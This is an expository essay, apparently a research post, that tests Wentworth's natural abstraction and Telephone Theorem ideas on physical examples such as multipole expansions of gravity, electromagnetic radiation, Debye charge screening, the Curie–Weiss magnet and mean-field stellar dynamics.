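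In general relativity, the gravitational field is the geometry of spacetime, and disturbances in it spread no faster than light. Chruściel dates the mathematical theory from about 1952, when Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat showed that Einstein's equations determine how suitable initial data evolve. These data are the geometry of space at one moment and its extrinsic curvature, which is roughly the rate at which the geometry is changing. A blanket around a star must therefore include both quantities on its surface, along with any matter that crosses it.

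### What the field costs

Fields make the graph sparse by adding an unlimited number of variables. A volume V can hold about 8πV/(3λ³) independent patterns of the electromagnetic field with wavelengths longer than λ. For a cubic metre and a wavelength of 500 nanometres (green light), that is about 7 × 10¹⁹ patterns, and the number grows without limit as λ shrinks.

This matters because the proof in Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* assumes that the mutual information is finite to start with. In a classical field without noise it can be infinite, because a single exact real number has infinitely many digits. Noise makes it finite if only finitely many patterns in the field are detectable above the noise. For example, a number that arrives with Gaussian noise at a thousandth of the signal's power conveys at most about five bits. So the argument relies on noise again, even when the field is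 perfectly local.

The other drawback is that the equations constrain distant places jointly at a single time. By Gauss's law, the total electric flux through any closed surface equals the charge inside divided by ε₀. If this holds at one moment, Maxwell's equations keep it true at all later ones. The field on a sphere one light-year in radius therefore determines the total charge inside at that same moment, as though the information had travelled faster than light.

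The electric field over a sphere about one light-year in radius encodes how much charge is inside at that moment. This does not require a signal faster than light, because charge is conserved and can enter or leave only through the sphere. If someone moves a charge near the centre, the field on the sphere does not change for about a year, so until then it does not encode the charge's new position.

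Gauss's law helps preserve blankets. The sealed box of gas had no exact blanket because its total number of molecules was known. If every molecule carried one unit of charge, the flux through a surface around the left half would give the number of molecules there, and the known total would no longer rule out an exact blanket. The flux is a single number that stays the same through every larger sphere enclosing no additional charge, so it is the kind of deterministic constraint that Wentworth's theorem identifies.

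But the constraint fixes only the total flux through the sphere. Adding a circulating field with no sources can redirect the flux, leaving parts of the sphere with none. General relativity allows something similar for mass. In *Localizing solutions of the Einstein constraint equations*, Carlotto and Schoen (2014) constructed initial data with positive total mass in which space is exactly flat outside a narrow cone. They can also arrange for massive bodies to have no effect on one another for any chosen length of time. *The seeds and silhouettes of optimal gravitational shielding* (Le Floch and LeFloch, 2026) describes data in which two outer regions each have the geometry that surrounds a small mass of a chosen size, while the total mass can be set independently of both.

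The mass cannot disappear from the whole sphere, because a space that is flat everywhere outside some finite region and contains no negative energy must also be flat inside. These fields are carefully engineered and not expected around real stars, but they show that the constraint does not by itself give the redundancy that a natural latent requires, since an observer looking from one direction might learn nothing about the total mass.

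### Light and the size of the summary

Radiation raises a separate difficulty because it can deliver fine detail across astronomical distances while still obeying the locality premise. The amount of detail depends on the size of the source and the wavelength.

Take a spherical source of radius a that emits waves of length λ, and describe the outgoing wave by its pattern over a sphere. A pattern of order l has up to l ripples around the sphere, so at the surface of the source each ripple is about 2πa/l long. If that is shorter than λ, the field dies away close to the source and very little of its energy escapes. Only orders up to about L = 2πa/λ travel far. Each order has 2l + 1 patterns, and light has two polarisations, so the number of independent patterns is

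N ≈ 2 Σ (2l + 1) = 2L(L + 2) ≈ 8π²(a/λ)² ≈ 79 (a/λ)²

where the sum runs from l = 1 to L. Gustafsson (2024), in *Degrees of freedom for radiating systems*, gives this estimate for large spheres and extends it to other shapes, for which the number depends on the average area of the shadow that the object casts. A cylinder with deep grooves has a lot of surface, but the grooves block one another, and it can send less than half as many patterns as its surface area suggests. The limit is not perfectly sharp. A transmitter can use somewhat higher orders by driving large currents, most of whose energy turns to heat, so the usable number rises slowly as noise falls.

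The formula counts patterns at one frequency. For the Sun in green light it gives about 10³², which is far fewer than the roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms in the Sun but still far too many for any mind to handle. This number does not shrink with distance, since in empty space a sphere ten times farther out receives all the same patterns. With gravity, only a handful of patterns escape, because large bodies move more slowly than light and mostly emit gravitational waves with wavelengths longer than the bodies themselves.

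In the discussion of Wentworth's theorem, a commenter objected that information can cross a large distance "in one hop", as when someone looks up and sees a star. The information in a century-old photograph of a star ten light-years away has covered 110 years in two hops. Wentworth answered that the light still passes through many layers of mostly empty space, where it could fade or hit something, and that the photograph could decay at any moment. He wrote that the journey feels like a single hop because each layer conserves the information almost perfectly and represents it in the same way.

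This answers the objection about blankets, but the summary is no longer small, because nearly all the information is still present at a distance. Another commenter noted that every pixel a person sees counts as information at a distance, although the person's model of the world contains much less information.

A real observer catches only a small part of the sphere. *Shadow Area and Degrees of Freedom for Free-Space Communication* (2024) relates the number of channels between a transmitter and a receiver to the shadow one casts on the other. When the two face each other far apart, the number for each polarisation is about A₁A₂/(λd)², where A₁ and A₂ are their areas and d is the distance. Through a pupil three millimetres wide, the Sun's disc in green light has about 1,900 distinguishable spots. For a star like the Sun four light-years away, the formula gives 0.3 even with a ten-metre telescope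 mirror, so the telescope cannot tell the star from a point. It can record only the star's direction, its brightness in each colour and polarisation, and how these change.

Two such telescopes fifty metres apart receive nearly independent fluctuations of the light wave, but they measure the same average brightness and spectrum. These averages are nearly a natural latent for the two telescopes. Most of the 10³² numbers describe fluctuations that differ from place to place, so they fail the redundancy condition.

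At close range, a summary can be redundant and still be large. The eye can distinguish about seven million spots on a printed page half a metre away, and everyone with a clear view can read the same few thousand letters. The text meets the redundancy condition for all of these readers, so any natural latent they share must include every letter. The number of letters is tiny compared with the number of atoms in the paper, but clear air will not reduce the text to a handful of numbers.

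## What a distant observer can learn of a source: multipoles and charge screening

A distant observer can learn a great deal about a source from its light, but very little from its steady gravitational field. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth imagines an astronomer who wants to predict the Sun's path and treats the other stars as point masses. At that range, a star's pull on the Sun depends almost entirely on its total mass and the position of its centre of mass. Wentworth later added the star's momentum to this summary, which then uses seven numbers to describe roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms.

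The example fits his definition of abstraction better than it fits his usual explanation, which is that noisy variables in between wipe out the detail. There is almost nothing between two stars to make noise, and the detail fades because of how the gravitational pulls of many pieces of matter add up. A commenter on one of his posts raised a similar doubt about a brick wall, which seems to hide what is behind it because it is opaque rather than noisy.

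### The shell theorem

Isaac Newton proved in 1687 that a spherical body pulls on everything outside it as if all its mass were at its centre. Gauss's law for gravity gives a shorter proof. It states that the inward flux of the gravitational field through any closed surface is 4πG times the mass inside.

1. Take a star whose density depends only on the distance from its centre. Rotating the star changes nothing, so the field at distance r must point towards the centre and have the same strength g(r) in every direction.

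2. The flux through a sphere of radius r is the sphere's area times the field strength, 4πr² g(r).

3. By Gauss's law this equals 4πG M(r), where M(r) is the mass within distance r. Hence g(r) = G M(r)/r².

Outside the star, M(r) is the total mass. A solid ball, a hollow shell and a single point of equal mass therefore pull identically on anything outside them. General relativity has a similar result, Birkhoff's theorem. The geometry of spacetime outside a spherical, uncharged star depends only on the star's mass, even while the star is collapsing.

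### The multipole expansion

Most bodies are not perfect spheres. Suppose that a body fits inside a sphere of radius a, and consider a piece of it with mass m at distance s from the centre. Its contribution to the potential at a point outside is −Gm/d, where d is the distance from the piece to the point. If the point is at distance r from the centre, then

1/d = Σ (sˡ/rˡ⁺¹) Pₗ(cos γ)

where l runs from 0 upwards, γ is the angle between the two directions as seen from the centre, and Pₗ is a fixed function (a Legendre polynomial) whose size never exceeds 1. Adding up all the pieces gives the multipole expansion:

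φ = −(G/r) Σₗ Σₘ Qₗₘ Yₗₘ / rˡ

Each Yₗₘ is a fixed pattern over the sphere, with finer ripples for larger l. The numbers Qₗₘ are the multipole moments, and they contain everything about the body that affects the field outside. Order 0 has one moment, the total mass. Order 1 has three, which give the position of the centre of mass and vanish if the astronomer places the origin there. Order 2 has five, which describe flattening and elongation. Order l has 2l + 1 moments, so a summary that stops at order L contains 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2L + 1) = (L + 1)² numbers.

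The error from stopping there is easy to bound. No piece is farther than a from the centre, so for each unit of mass the dropped terms add up to at most

Σ aˡ/rˡ⁺¹ (from l = L + 1 upwards) = (a/r)ᴸ⁺¹/(r − a)

multiplied by G. At ten times the body's radius, a summary of 16 numbers (L = 3) gives the potential to within about one part in 9,000. The bound does not depend on how many atoms the body contains.

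Wentworth's summary of a star consists of orders 0 and 1, plus the momentum, which the astronomer uses to predict where the centre of mass will go. For the Sun seen from the nearest star, a/r is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the orders above 1 contribute at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the potential, even if the Sun were as lopsided as possible.

### The Earth from far away and from close up

The Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge slightly changes its pull on the Moon. Abd-Elmotaal, in *Evaluation of the EGM2008 Geopotential Model for Egypt*, lists the values that a standard gravity model uses, including an equatorial radius of 6,378 km and a coefficient for the flattening pattern. In the more common convention this coefficient is J₂ = 0.00108. When the Moon is above the equator, the bulge raises the Earth's pull on it by a fraction

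(3/2) J₂ (a/r)² ≈ 1.5 × 0.00108 × (6,378/384,400)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

or about four and a half parts in ten million. Finer features matter far less. At the Moon's distance, the factor (a/r)ˡ for order 300 is about 10⁻⁵³⁴.

People who work close to the Earth need much longer summaries of its gravity. *The Development and Evaluation of the Earth Gravitational Model 2008 (EGM2008)* (Pavlis, Holmes and colleagues) describes a model that extends to order 2159 and has about 4.7 million coefficients. The first models of this kind, in 1952, stopped at order 8 and so had 81 coefficients. Most of the fine detail in EGM2008 comes from land and aircraft measurements and from radar measurements of sea height.

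Satellite data alone give less detail. *GOCO06s* (Kvas, Brockmann and colleagues, 2021) combines more than a billion observations from 19 satellites over 15 years, and its model stops at order 300, or about 90,000 coefficients. High-flying satellites that ground stations track by laser mainly determine orders 2 to 5. The GRACE satellites, which flew lower, account for most of the orders up to about 130. GOCE is the main contributor from there to order 300. It flew only about 255 km above the ground and carried an instrument that measured how gravity varied from point to point. The size of a sufficient summary of the Earth's gravity therefore depends on its use, since a few numbers are enough to predict the Moon's motion but a surveyor may need millions.

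### What geometry does and what noise does

Suppose that an observer can detect any part of the potential larger than 1/S of the leading term, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. Order l is at most about (a/r)ˡ times the leading term. It can be detectable only if (a/r)ˡ is at least 1/S, which gives a highest usable order of

L ≈ ln S / ln(r/a)

For S equal to one billion, the limits are as follows.

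| Distance from the centre, in radii of the source | Highest usable order | Numbers in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (a low satellite) | 528 | about 280,000 |
| 2 | 29 | 900 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 60 (the Moon, for the Earth) | 5 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 |

These are upper bounds, and real bodies usually have much smaller moments than their size would allow, as the Earth's J₂ illustrates. For an observer with a given instrument, S also falls with distance because the whole field gets weaker.

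This limit is still much lower than the Markov blanket limit, which grows with the source's surface area. At a distance of ten source radii, the gravitational summary has at most 100 numbers, whatever the source's size.

Far from the source, better instruments add few orders, because L depends on the logarithm of S. A billion repeated measurements with independent errors would improve S by a factor of about 32,000. This would add two or three orders at the Moon's distance, but about 260 for a satellite at 1.04 radii. At ten radii, an observer whose instruments are a million times better can use 15 orders instead of 9, and the first nine are the same for both observers. This favours the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since minds with very different senses would agree about the most important numbers and differ only about how many orders to include.

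Without noise, a distant observer could recover every multipole moment of the source. Each moment's contribution shrinks as 1/rˡ⁺¹, a known factor that the observer could correct for. The static field on one sphere around the body therefore determines the field on every larger sphere, and vice versa. In the terms of the Telephone Theorem, every moment is a deterministic constraint between successive blankets, so none is lost along this chain. Higher moments fade faster with distance, and noise determines how many of them can be measured.

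The noise can be entirely in the observer's instrument, whereas Wentworth's account places it in the space between the source and the observer. The theorem doesn't cover loss caused by noise in the instrument, because his chain of blankets consists of the fields themselves.

Measurement noise also affects what a natural latent must contain. Newton's potential is so smooth in empty space that its exact values in any small region determine it throughout the connected empty space around the body. Two observers in different directions with perfect measurements could therefore each work out every moment, and a natural latent for them would have to contain the infinite list. With realistic measurements, both can recover only the first few moments. Given those, the rest of each observer's data is mostly that observer's own error, so the low-order moments are approximately a natural latent.

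### What never leaves the source

Geometry does destroy some information about the source, but before the first blanket. For example, moving the mass of a uniform spherical shell inside the Earth to a smaller, concentric uniform shell would not change any multipole moment. More generally, the density inside a body depends on three coordinates, while the field outside is determined by its values on a surface, which has only two. Infinitely many interiors therefore fit any exterior field, however precisely it is measured.

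Geophysicists need other evidence to study the Earth's interior. J₂ is the difference between the Earth's polar and equatorial moments of inertia, divided by Ma². The precession of the Earth's axis gives the same difference divided by the polar moment. Combining the two gives a polar moment of about 0.33 Ma². A uniform ball would have 0.4 Ma², so the Earth's mass must be concentrated towards its centre. Earthquake waves provide far more detail because they pass through the interior.

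In general relativity, a compact body's orbit depends very little on its internal structure, even when gravity inside it is as strong as in a neutron star. Physicists call this effacement. A non-rotating star in orbit with another moves almost exactly as a point mass would until tides change its shape. The companion's tidal field falls as 1/r³, and the distortion it causes alters the orbital force by a fraction of order (R/r)⁵, where R is the star's radius and r is the distance between the two stars. For a neutron star, R is only a few times GM/c², and GM/(rc²) is comparable to (v/c)², where v is the orbital speed. The correction is therefore of order (v/c)¹⁰, or fifth post-Newtonian order.

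In August 2017 the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded gravitational waves from two neutron stars spiralling together, an event known as GW170817. Treating the stars as point masses was adequate for most of the recorded signal, but near the end they were close enough that the description needed one more parameter, the tidal deformability Λ = (2/3) k₂ (Rc²/GM)⁵, where k₂ depends on the star's internal structure. The first analysis, which assumed that the stars spun slowly, put Λ below about 800 for a star of 1.4 solar masses. Because Λ depends on the fifth power of the radius R, even this loose limit ruled out radii much above 13 or 14 km.

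### Multipole summaries in simulations

Astronomers use these summaries whenever they simulate a galaxy. A million particles make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, too many to compute at every step. The fast multipole method, which Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin published in 1987, avoids most of the work:

1. Divide space into nested boxes, and calculate the multipole moments of the particles in each of the smallest ones.
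2. Combine the moments of small boxes to get those of the larger boxes that contain them.
3. For any two boxes that are far apart compared with their size, convert the moments of one into a smooth field across the other.
4. Pass these fields down to the individual particles, and calculate the forces between near neighbours directly.

*SWIFT* (2023) describes a cosmology code that uses this method, whose work grows in proportion to the number of particles rather than its square. Low orders are often enough. *A Scalable Fast Multipole Method Poisson Solver for the RAMSES code* (2026) describes a solver that stores ten coefficients per cell, for orders 0 to 2. Nine would be enough to describe the field outside the cell, but working in x, y and z coordinates adds a tenth. Including the next order would double the memory. In tests, the solver was about as accurate as the code's existing one, although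 its intended uses do not need the very high precision of simulations that track individual stars.

Errors add up when a program truncates expansions for both the source group and the target group. For a unit source and two groups of equal size, the classic error bound has the same form as the bound for a single multipole expansion and accounts for only one of the two truncations. *On the Approximation of Local Expansions of Laplace Potentials* (2020) shows that this bound can fail when the source, the target and the centres of the two groups lie on a line. The corrected bound is twice as large.

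Approximate summaries can also violate conservation of momentum. Direct summation over pairs conserves total momentum, but a multipole method may not. If particle A responds to the exact position of B, but B responds only to a group that includes A, the two forces need not be equal and opposite. *Momentum-conserving self-gravity in the Phantom* (2026) addresses this problem. Wentworth lists momentum among the numbers that summarize a star, so an otherwise accurate summary of forces could still make a prediction inaccurate over many steps.

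These programs represent a particle differently at different distances. They use its exact position to compute its effect on near neighbours, the moments of a small group around it for a box farther away, and only the moments of a much larger group for a very distant box. All the particles still attract one another, but the programs never have to work with the complete interaction graph.

### How charges hide one another

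Electric forces also follow an inverse-square law, so the multipole contributions to an isolated charged body's field fade with distance in the same way. But charges can be positive or negative, and in a fluid of mobile charges, opposite charges gather around any given charge and cancel its far field, including the contribution of order 0. This physical process is called charge screening, and it is different from the statistical screening off of one variable from another.

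Peter Debye and Erich Hückel worked out the standard theory of charge screening in 1923. *Coulomb systems at low density* (Brydges and Martin, 1998) reviews it and later proofs. The argument for salt water follows.

1. Fix an ion of charge q at the origin and let φ(r) be the average potential around it. At temperature T, ions of type i, which have charge eᵢ and average density nᵢ, have density nᵢ e^(−eᵢφ/kT) at distance r.

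2. Where eᵢφ is small compared with kT, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x. The average charge density is then Σ eᵢnᵢ − (φ/kT) Σ eᵢ²nᵢ. The first sum is zero because the solution as a whole is neutral.

3. The potential obeys Δφ = −(charge density)/ε, where ε is the permittivity of water. Away from the fixed ion, this becomes Δφ = φ/λ², with λ = √(εkT / Σ eᵢ²nᵢ).

4. The solution that dies away at large distances is φ(r) = q e^(−r/λ)/(4πεr).

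The distance λ is the Debye length. The formula gives about one nanometre for 0.1 moles of table salt per litre at 300 K, an example from Alastuey's *Quantum Coulomb systems* (2010). Ten nanometres away, the ion's potential is about 35 millionths of what it would be without the salt. In a hydrogen plasma like a fusion reactor's, with 10²⁰ protons per cubic metre at about 100 million kelvin, the Debye length is about 0.05 mm.

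Step 1 replaces the fluctuating potential with its average, which is reasonable if many charges contribute to it. A sphere one Debye length in radius contains about 100 million particles in the fusion plasma but, on average, only about half an ion in the salt water. Alastuey nevertheless reports that the theory works reasonably well for most ordinary salt solutions, largely because water weakens electric forces by a factor of about 80.

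David Brydges and Paul Federbush proved in 1980 that exponential charge screening is not an artefact of the averaging. As Brydges and Martin summarise this result and its extensions, the correlations between classical charges decay exponentially, over roughly the Debye length, if many particles lie within a Debye length, very few are close enough to touch, and the charges balance. The original proof also assumed earthed walls and charges in simple whole-number ratios. John Imbrie later removed the restriction on ratios.

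Brydges and Martin note that in this regime, a cloud forms around any fixed group of charges and cancels all its multipole moments on average. A distant observer who studies the average static field therefore learns nothing about the group's shape or even its total charge. Gauss's law still holds, but the flux through a large sphere now depends on the cloud's charge as well as the group's.

If someone adds extra charge to an insulated flask of salt water, the excess moves to the boundary. Because charge is conserved, an observer outside can still measure the total. That is again the only number they can recover, so they can't tell where in the flask the charge was added.

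Charge screening also restores a kind of locality to models that leave out the field and therefore link every pair of charges directly. Once a chemist averages over the surrounding salt, two dissolved ions more than a few nanometres apart have almost no effective interaction, so the chemist can ignore distant pairs.

### The limits of charge screening

Exponential screening requires free charges. Brydges and Martin give a proof that fluids of neutral molecules with fixed dipoles do not screen charges exponentially at any density or temperature. Such molecules reduce a distant charge's field only by a limited factor. In salt water, the water reduces the field by a factor of 80, and the salt makes it decay exponentially.

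Screening also applies to static electric fields but not to light, which escapes the Sun even though the Sun is a plasma. Even where correlations between charges decay exponentially, correlations between the electric fields at two points a distance r apart fall only as 1/r³, with a strength that depends only on temperature. This makes the choice of variables awkward for Wentworth, because fields are needed to make the interactions short-range, but only the correlations between charges decay quickly.

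Quantum mechanics weakens the result for charges too. In a classical system at equilibrium, the probabilities of positions do not depend on how fast the particles move, so it doesn't matter that a real screening cloud takes time to adjust. Quantum theory links positions and motion. Each charge fluctuates over a small distance, its thermal de Broglie wavelength, so it acts as a rapidly changing dipole that the surrounding charges cannot fully cancel. Two such dipoles a distance r apart interact with a strength proportional to 1/r³. Averaging over their directions removes the first-order effect, and the square of the interaction leaves a correlation that falls as 1/r⁶.

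Brydges and Martin give a formula for this tail in the case of two quantum particles in a hot classical plasma:

ħ⁴e⁴ / (240 m² (kT)⁴ r⁶)

for two particles of charge e and mass m, in units where the Coulomb energy is e²/r. For two electrons in the fusion plasma, the tail overtakes the exponential term at about 116 Debye lengths, or six millimetres. The correlation by then is around 10⁻⁶¹. The exponential law fails in principle, but no observer would notice. Alastuey wrote in 2010 that the evidence for such tails in fully quantum systems was strong, though nobody had yet proved it rigorously.

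The energy of van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neutral atoms, also falls off as 1/r⁶, and these forces can have visible effects. Alastuey calculates that free charges in a cool, dilute hydrogen gas reduce them only slightly, by a fraction proportional to the temperature. At long range, the reduction does not depend on the number of free charges. Still, a 1/r⁶ interaction is close to short-range for most purposes, because the combined strength of all the interactions beyond a distance D falls as 1/D³. For an unscreened 1/r potential from charges of one sign, that total would be infinite.

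Gravity has no counterpart to charge screening because mass has only one sign. In Debye and Hückel's second step, the constant term vanishes because positive and negative charges balance. With masses it cannot vanish, and the term proportional to φ has the opposite sign, so matter that gathers round a mass adds to its pull. The electric repulsion between two protons is about 10³⁶ times stronger than their gravitational attraction, but the charges in the Earth and the Moon cancel almost exactly while their masses add. Because masses add, a large self-gravitating cloud is also prone to collapse, so its statistics differ greatly from those of salt water.

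## Gravity and mean-field systems: summaries without a sparse graph

Gravity has no counterpart to charge screening, so a model that leaves out the gravitational field still has a complete interaction graph and no Markov blankets. A simple model of a magnet shows that small summaries can exist anyway.

### A magnet in which every spin interacts with every other

The Curie–Weiss model has N spins, each of which points up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Its energy is

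E = −(J/2N) (Σ sᵢ)²

Multiplying out the square gives a term of equal strength for every pair of spins. The factor 1/N keeps the energy per spin finite as the magnet grows. A state has probability proportional to e^(KM²/2N), where M = Σ sᵢ and K = J/kT.

The square in the exponent ties all the spins together. *The Curie-Weiss model* (2019) removes it with a device called the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation:

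1. For any number a, e^(a²/2) = (1/√2π) ∫ e^(−x²/2 + ax) dx. This follows from the fact that the area under a normal curve is one.

2. Put a = M√(K/N) and x = y√(N/K). The probability of a state is then proportional to ∫ e^(−Ny²/2K) e^(yM) dy.

3. Since M is a sum, e^(yM) is a product of separate factors e^(ysᵢ), one for each spin. Given y, the spins are therefore exactly independent, and each has the average value tanh y.

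So the single number y screens off every spin from every other, although no set of spins does. Given the spins, y is normally distributed with mean KM/N and standard deviation √(K/N), so it is a slightly noisy version of the magnetisation per spin. The noise is necessary because anyone who knew M exactly could count the up spins in one half of the magnet and work out the number in the other half, as with the sealed box that holds a known number of molecules.

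In a large magnet, y is almost certain to be close to a value that satisfies m = tanh(Km), where m = tanh y is the average spin. If K is below 1, the only solution is m = 0. At K = 1.5, m settles near +0.86 or −0.86, with equal probability. A single spin then matches the sign of m about 93% of the time, and seeing only that spin leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the sign. Seeing 11 spins reduces the uncertainty to about 0.0002 bits, and their majority gives the wrong sign about four times in 100,000.

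The sign therefore meets the redundancy condition for a natural latent very closely if the observables are blocks of spins rather than single spins. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping rolls of a biased die in the same way, because their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. The mediation condition also holds approximately, because small blocks of a large magnet are almost independent given the sign. Even two halves of the magnet share only about 0.045 bits given the sign, whatever the magnet's size.

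Every spin in the mean-field magnet interacts equally with every other, so there is no notion of distance between spins and the Telephone Theorem does not apply. Two agents that model the blocks of spins will still both need the sign of the magnetization, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes nothing about the graph.

### Exchangeable variables

This example reflects a more general result about exchangeable variables, whose joint probabilities stay the same when the variables are shuffled. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two-valued variables has the same probabilities as drawing a number p at random from some distribution and then tossing independent coins that each land heads with probability p. Given p, the variables are independent, and the long-run frequency of heads in any infinite subset determines p exactly. So p is an exact natural latent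 for any two infinite blocks, whatever interactions produced the sequence.

A finite symmetric collection need not be a mixture of this kind. Liggett, Steif and Tóth (2007), in *Statistical mechanical systems on complete graphs, infinite exchangeability, finite extensions*, explain that the Curie–Weiss magnet is one for every N when J is positive. It is not a mixture when J is negative, because the spins then tend to disagree and a mixture cannot produce negative correlations. Seeing one coin land heads cannot lower the estimate of p. They also add a term that links the spins three at a time. If this term's strength stays fixed as N grows, no sufficiently large magnet is a mixture.

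The earlier example of two fair coins and their exclusive-or is exchangeable too. Each pair is independent, so a mixture would need p to be exactly 1/2. That would make all three independent, which they are not. *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (2015) proves that every finite exchangeable collection is a mixture if some of the weights may be negative. But negative weights are not probabilities, so they do not describe a hidden variable that a mind could learn.

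These failures matter little to an observer who sees a small part of the system. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that the joint distribution of any k out of N exchangeable two-valued variables is within a distance of order k/N of a mixture of distributions in which the variables are independent and identically distributed. For example, suppose a million bits are random except that the number of 1s is always even. Any 999,999 of them behave like independent fair coin flips, so only someone who reads every bit can detect the rule.

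*A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (2023) notes that the Ising model has no such mixing variable. Each region of the Ising model instead has a Markov blanket, which grows with the region's surface. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, which has the densest possible graph, one number can replace the blanket for a region of any size.

### Particles that follow an average field

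Stars move, and the pull between two of them depends on where they are, so a single number cannot describe a galaxy. Astronomers use a density f(x,v,t) instead, which gives the number of stars at each position x and velocity v. The Vlasov equation describes how it changes:

∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf + g·∇ᵥf = 0

Here g is the gravitational acceleration due to the whole smoothed-out density. Each star moves through this average field, and the equation does not include the exact positions of the other stars.

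To justify the equation, mathematicians let N grow while the total mass stays fixed, so that each particle's pull shrinks as 1/N. They then try to prove that if the particles start out independent, any fixed number of them remain nearly independent, each with density f. This property is called "propagation of chaos", where "chaos" means independence. If it holds, f mediates between the particles much as y does between the spins.

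Werner Braun and Klaus Hepp in 1977, and Roland Dobrushin in 1979, proved the result for Lipschitz forces, whose values at two places differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. With such a force, N particles treated as N spikes of density themselves obey the Vlasov equation. The distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most e^(Ct) after time t, where C depends on the force. As N grows, the spikes match the smooth initial density more closely, so at any fixed later time they also match the solution that starts from that density more closely.

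Newton's force is not Lipschitz, because it grows without limit as two particles approach. Three recent results come close to it:

- Feistl-Held and Pickl (2025), in *On the mean-field limit for the Vlasov-Poisson system*, treat the inverse-square force in three dimensions but weaken it at separations below about N^(−5/12) of the system's size. For 10¹¹ stars that is roughly an eighth of the typical distance to the nearest neighbour. The probability that any particle strays more than N^(−1/6) from its mean-field path falls faster than any power of N.
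- Duerinckx and Jabin (2026), in *Derivation of 2D Vlasov-Poisson for classical particles with Coulomb interactions*, need no such cut-off in two dimensions, where the corresponding force falls as 1/r. Their proof covers attraction and repulsion, for as long as the solution of the Vlasov equation stays regular enough.
- Nam and Nguyen (2026), in *Propagation of chaos with singular potentials*, cover potentials of the form 1/r^α in three dimensions for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They add small random kicks that vanish as N grows. Newton's potential has α = 1, and in November 2026 they described that case as "an outstanding open problem".

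These proofs are hard because of close encounters, in which one neighbour's pull can outweigh all the others. Gravity's long range is not the difficulty, since distant particles are numerous and each pulls weakly, so their pulls average out well. Feistl-Held and Pickl sort the particles into "good", "bad" and "superbad" according to how closely and how slowly they are due to pass another particle, and show that all but a tiny fraction are good.

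The density f is a large mediator. It depends on three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, so even a coarse description with ten bins per coordinate has a million cells. Averaging explains why an astronomer can ignore the individual stars, but not why a few numbers should be enough to describe a galaxy.

### How long the average lasts

With a finite number of stars, the averaged description slowly becomes inaccurate as stars deflect one another individually. Hamilton and Fouvry (2024), in *Kinetic Theory of Stellar Systems*, give a simple version of an estimate by the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar:

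1. A star moving at speed v that passes another of mass m at distance b receives a sideways kick of about 2Gm/(bv).

2. In time t it passes about 2πnvt b db stars at distances between b and b + db, where n is the number of stars per unit volume.

3. The kicks point in random directions, so their squares add up, to (8πG²m²nt/v) ∫ db/b. Every doubling of the distance contributes the same amount, because distant stars give weaker kicks but there are more of them.

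4. The star has forgotten its original motion when this total reaches v². For a system that its own gravity holds together, this takes about 0.1 N/ln N crossing times, where a crossing time is the time a star takes to cross the system.

*Galactic Dynamics*, the textbook by James Binney and Scott Tremaine, gives a slightly more exact version, N/(8 ln N), which *Relaxation times calculated from angular deflections* also uses. For a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars, this is about 5 × 10⁸ crossing times. If each crossing takes 100 million years, the total is 5 × 10¹⁶ years, more than three million times the age of the universe.

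A globular cluster, a dense ball of perhaps 100,000 stars, relaxes much sooner than a galaxy. With a crossing time of about 100,000 years, the formula gives roughly 100 million years. Hamilton and Fouvry's rough estimate leaves out the factor of 8 ln N and gives 10 billion years, about the age of such clusters. On either estimate, individual encounters between stars matter in a globular cluster but hardly at all in a galaxy.

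This estimate goes far beyond what mathematicians have proved. Dobrushin's bound allows the initial error to grow by a factor of up to e^(Ct), so it guarantees accuracy only for a time proportional to ln N. Even with a long relaxation time, disc galaxies can change substantially within a few billion years, much faster than encounters between stars could change them. Large groups of stars move together in spiral arms and bars, and these alter the average field itself.

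### Clusters that heat up as they lose energy

The standard summary of a gas works because energy is additive, so the energy of the whole is the sum of the energies of its parts. With short-range forces, two halves of a system interact at their boundary, and the energy of that interaction is negligible when the system is large. *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions* (Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo, 2009) uses the Curie–Weiss magnet to show how additivity fails. Two separate magnets of N/2 spins, one entirely up and the other entirely down, each have energy −JN/4. Joined into one magnet of N spins, they have a total energy of zero instead of −JN/2, and making them larger does not reduce the difference.

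The same problem arises whenever the potential falls as 1/r^α and α is no greater than the number of spatial dimensions. Gravity, with α = 1 in three dimensions, is well inside this range, so the energies of the two halves of a star cluster do not determine the energy of the whole.

Gravity also reverses the usual relation between energy and temperature. For a cluster in a steady state, the virial theorem states that 2K + W = 0, where K here is the total kinetic energy of the stars and W is their potential energy. The total energy is then E = K + W = −K. If temperature measures the stars' random motion, so that K = (3/2)NkT, the heat capacity is

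dE/dT = −(3/2)Nk

A cluster has a negative heat capacity, since it expands and cools when it gains energy and shrinks and heats up when it loses energy. Astronomers had known of this behavior since the nineteenth century, but it seemed to contradict a theorem of statistical mechanics. The theorem states that a system in contact with a large heat bath has a heat capacity equal to the variance of its energy divided by kT², which cannot be negative. Walter Thirring resolved this around 1970 by pointing out that the theorem does not cover isolated systems. With long-range forces, fixing a system's energy can give different predictions from fixing its temperature, whereas for an ordinary large system the predictions agree.

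Donald Lynden-Bell and Roger Wood had meanwhile studied a ball of self-gravitating gas in a spherical container. In *Negative Specific Heat in Astronomy, Physics and Chemistry*, Lynden-Bell reports that the isolated gas is stable and has a negative heat capacity when it is between 32.2 and 709 times denser at the centre than at the edge. Above a ratio of 709, it has no stable equilibrium. The core loses heat to the outer parts, which makes it shrink and grow hotter, so it loses heat even faster. Lynden-Bell and Wood called this the gravothermal catastrophe. *Caloric curves of classical self-gravitating systems in general relativity* (2019) says they linked it to the dense cores and swollen outer layers of red giant stars.

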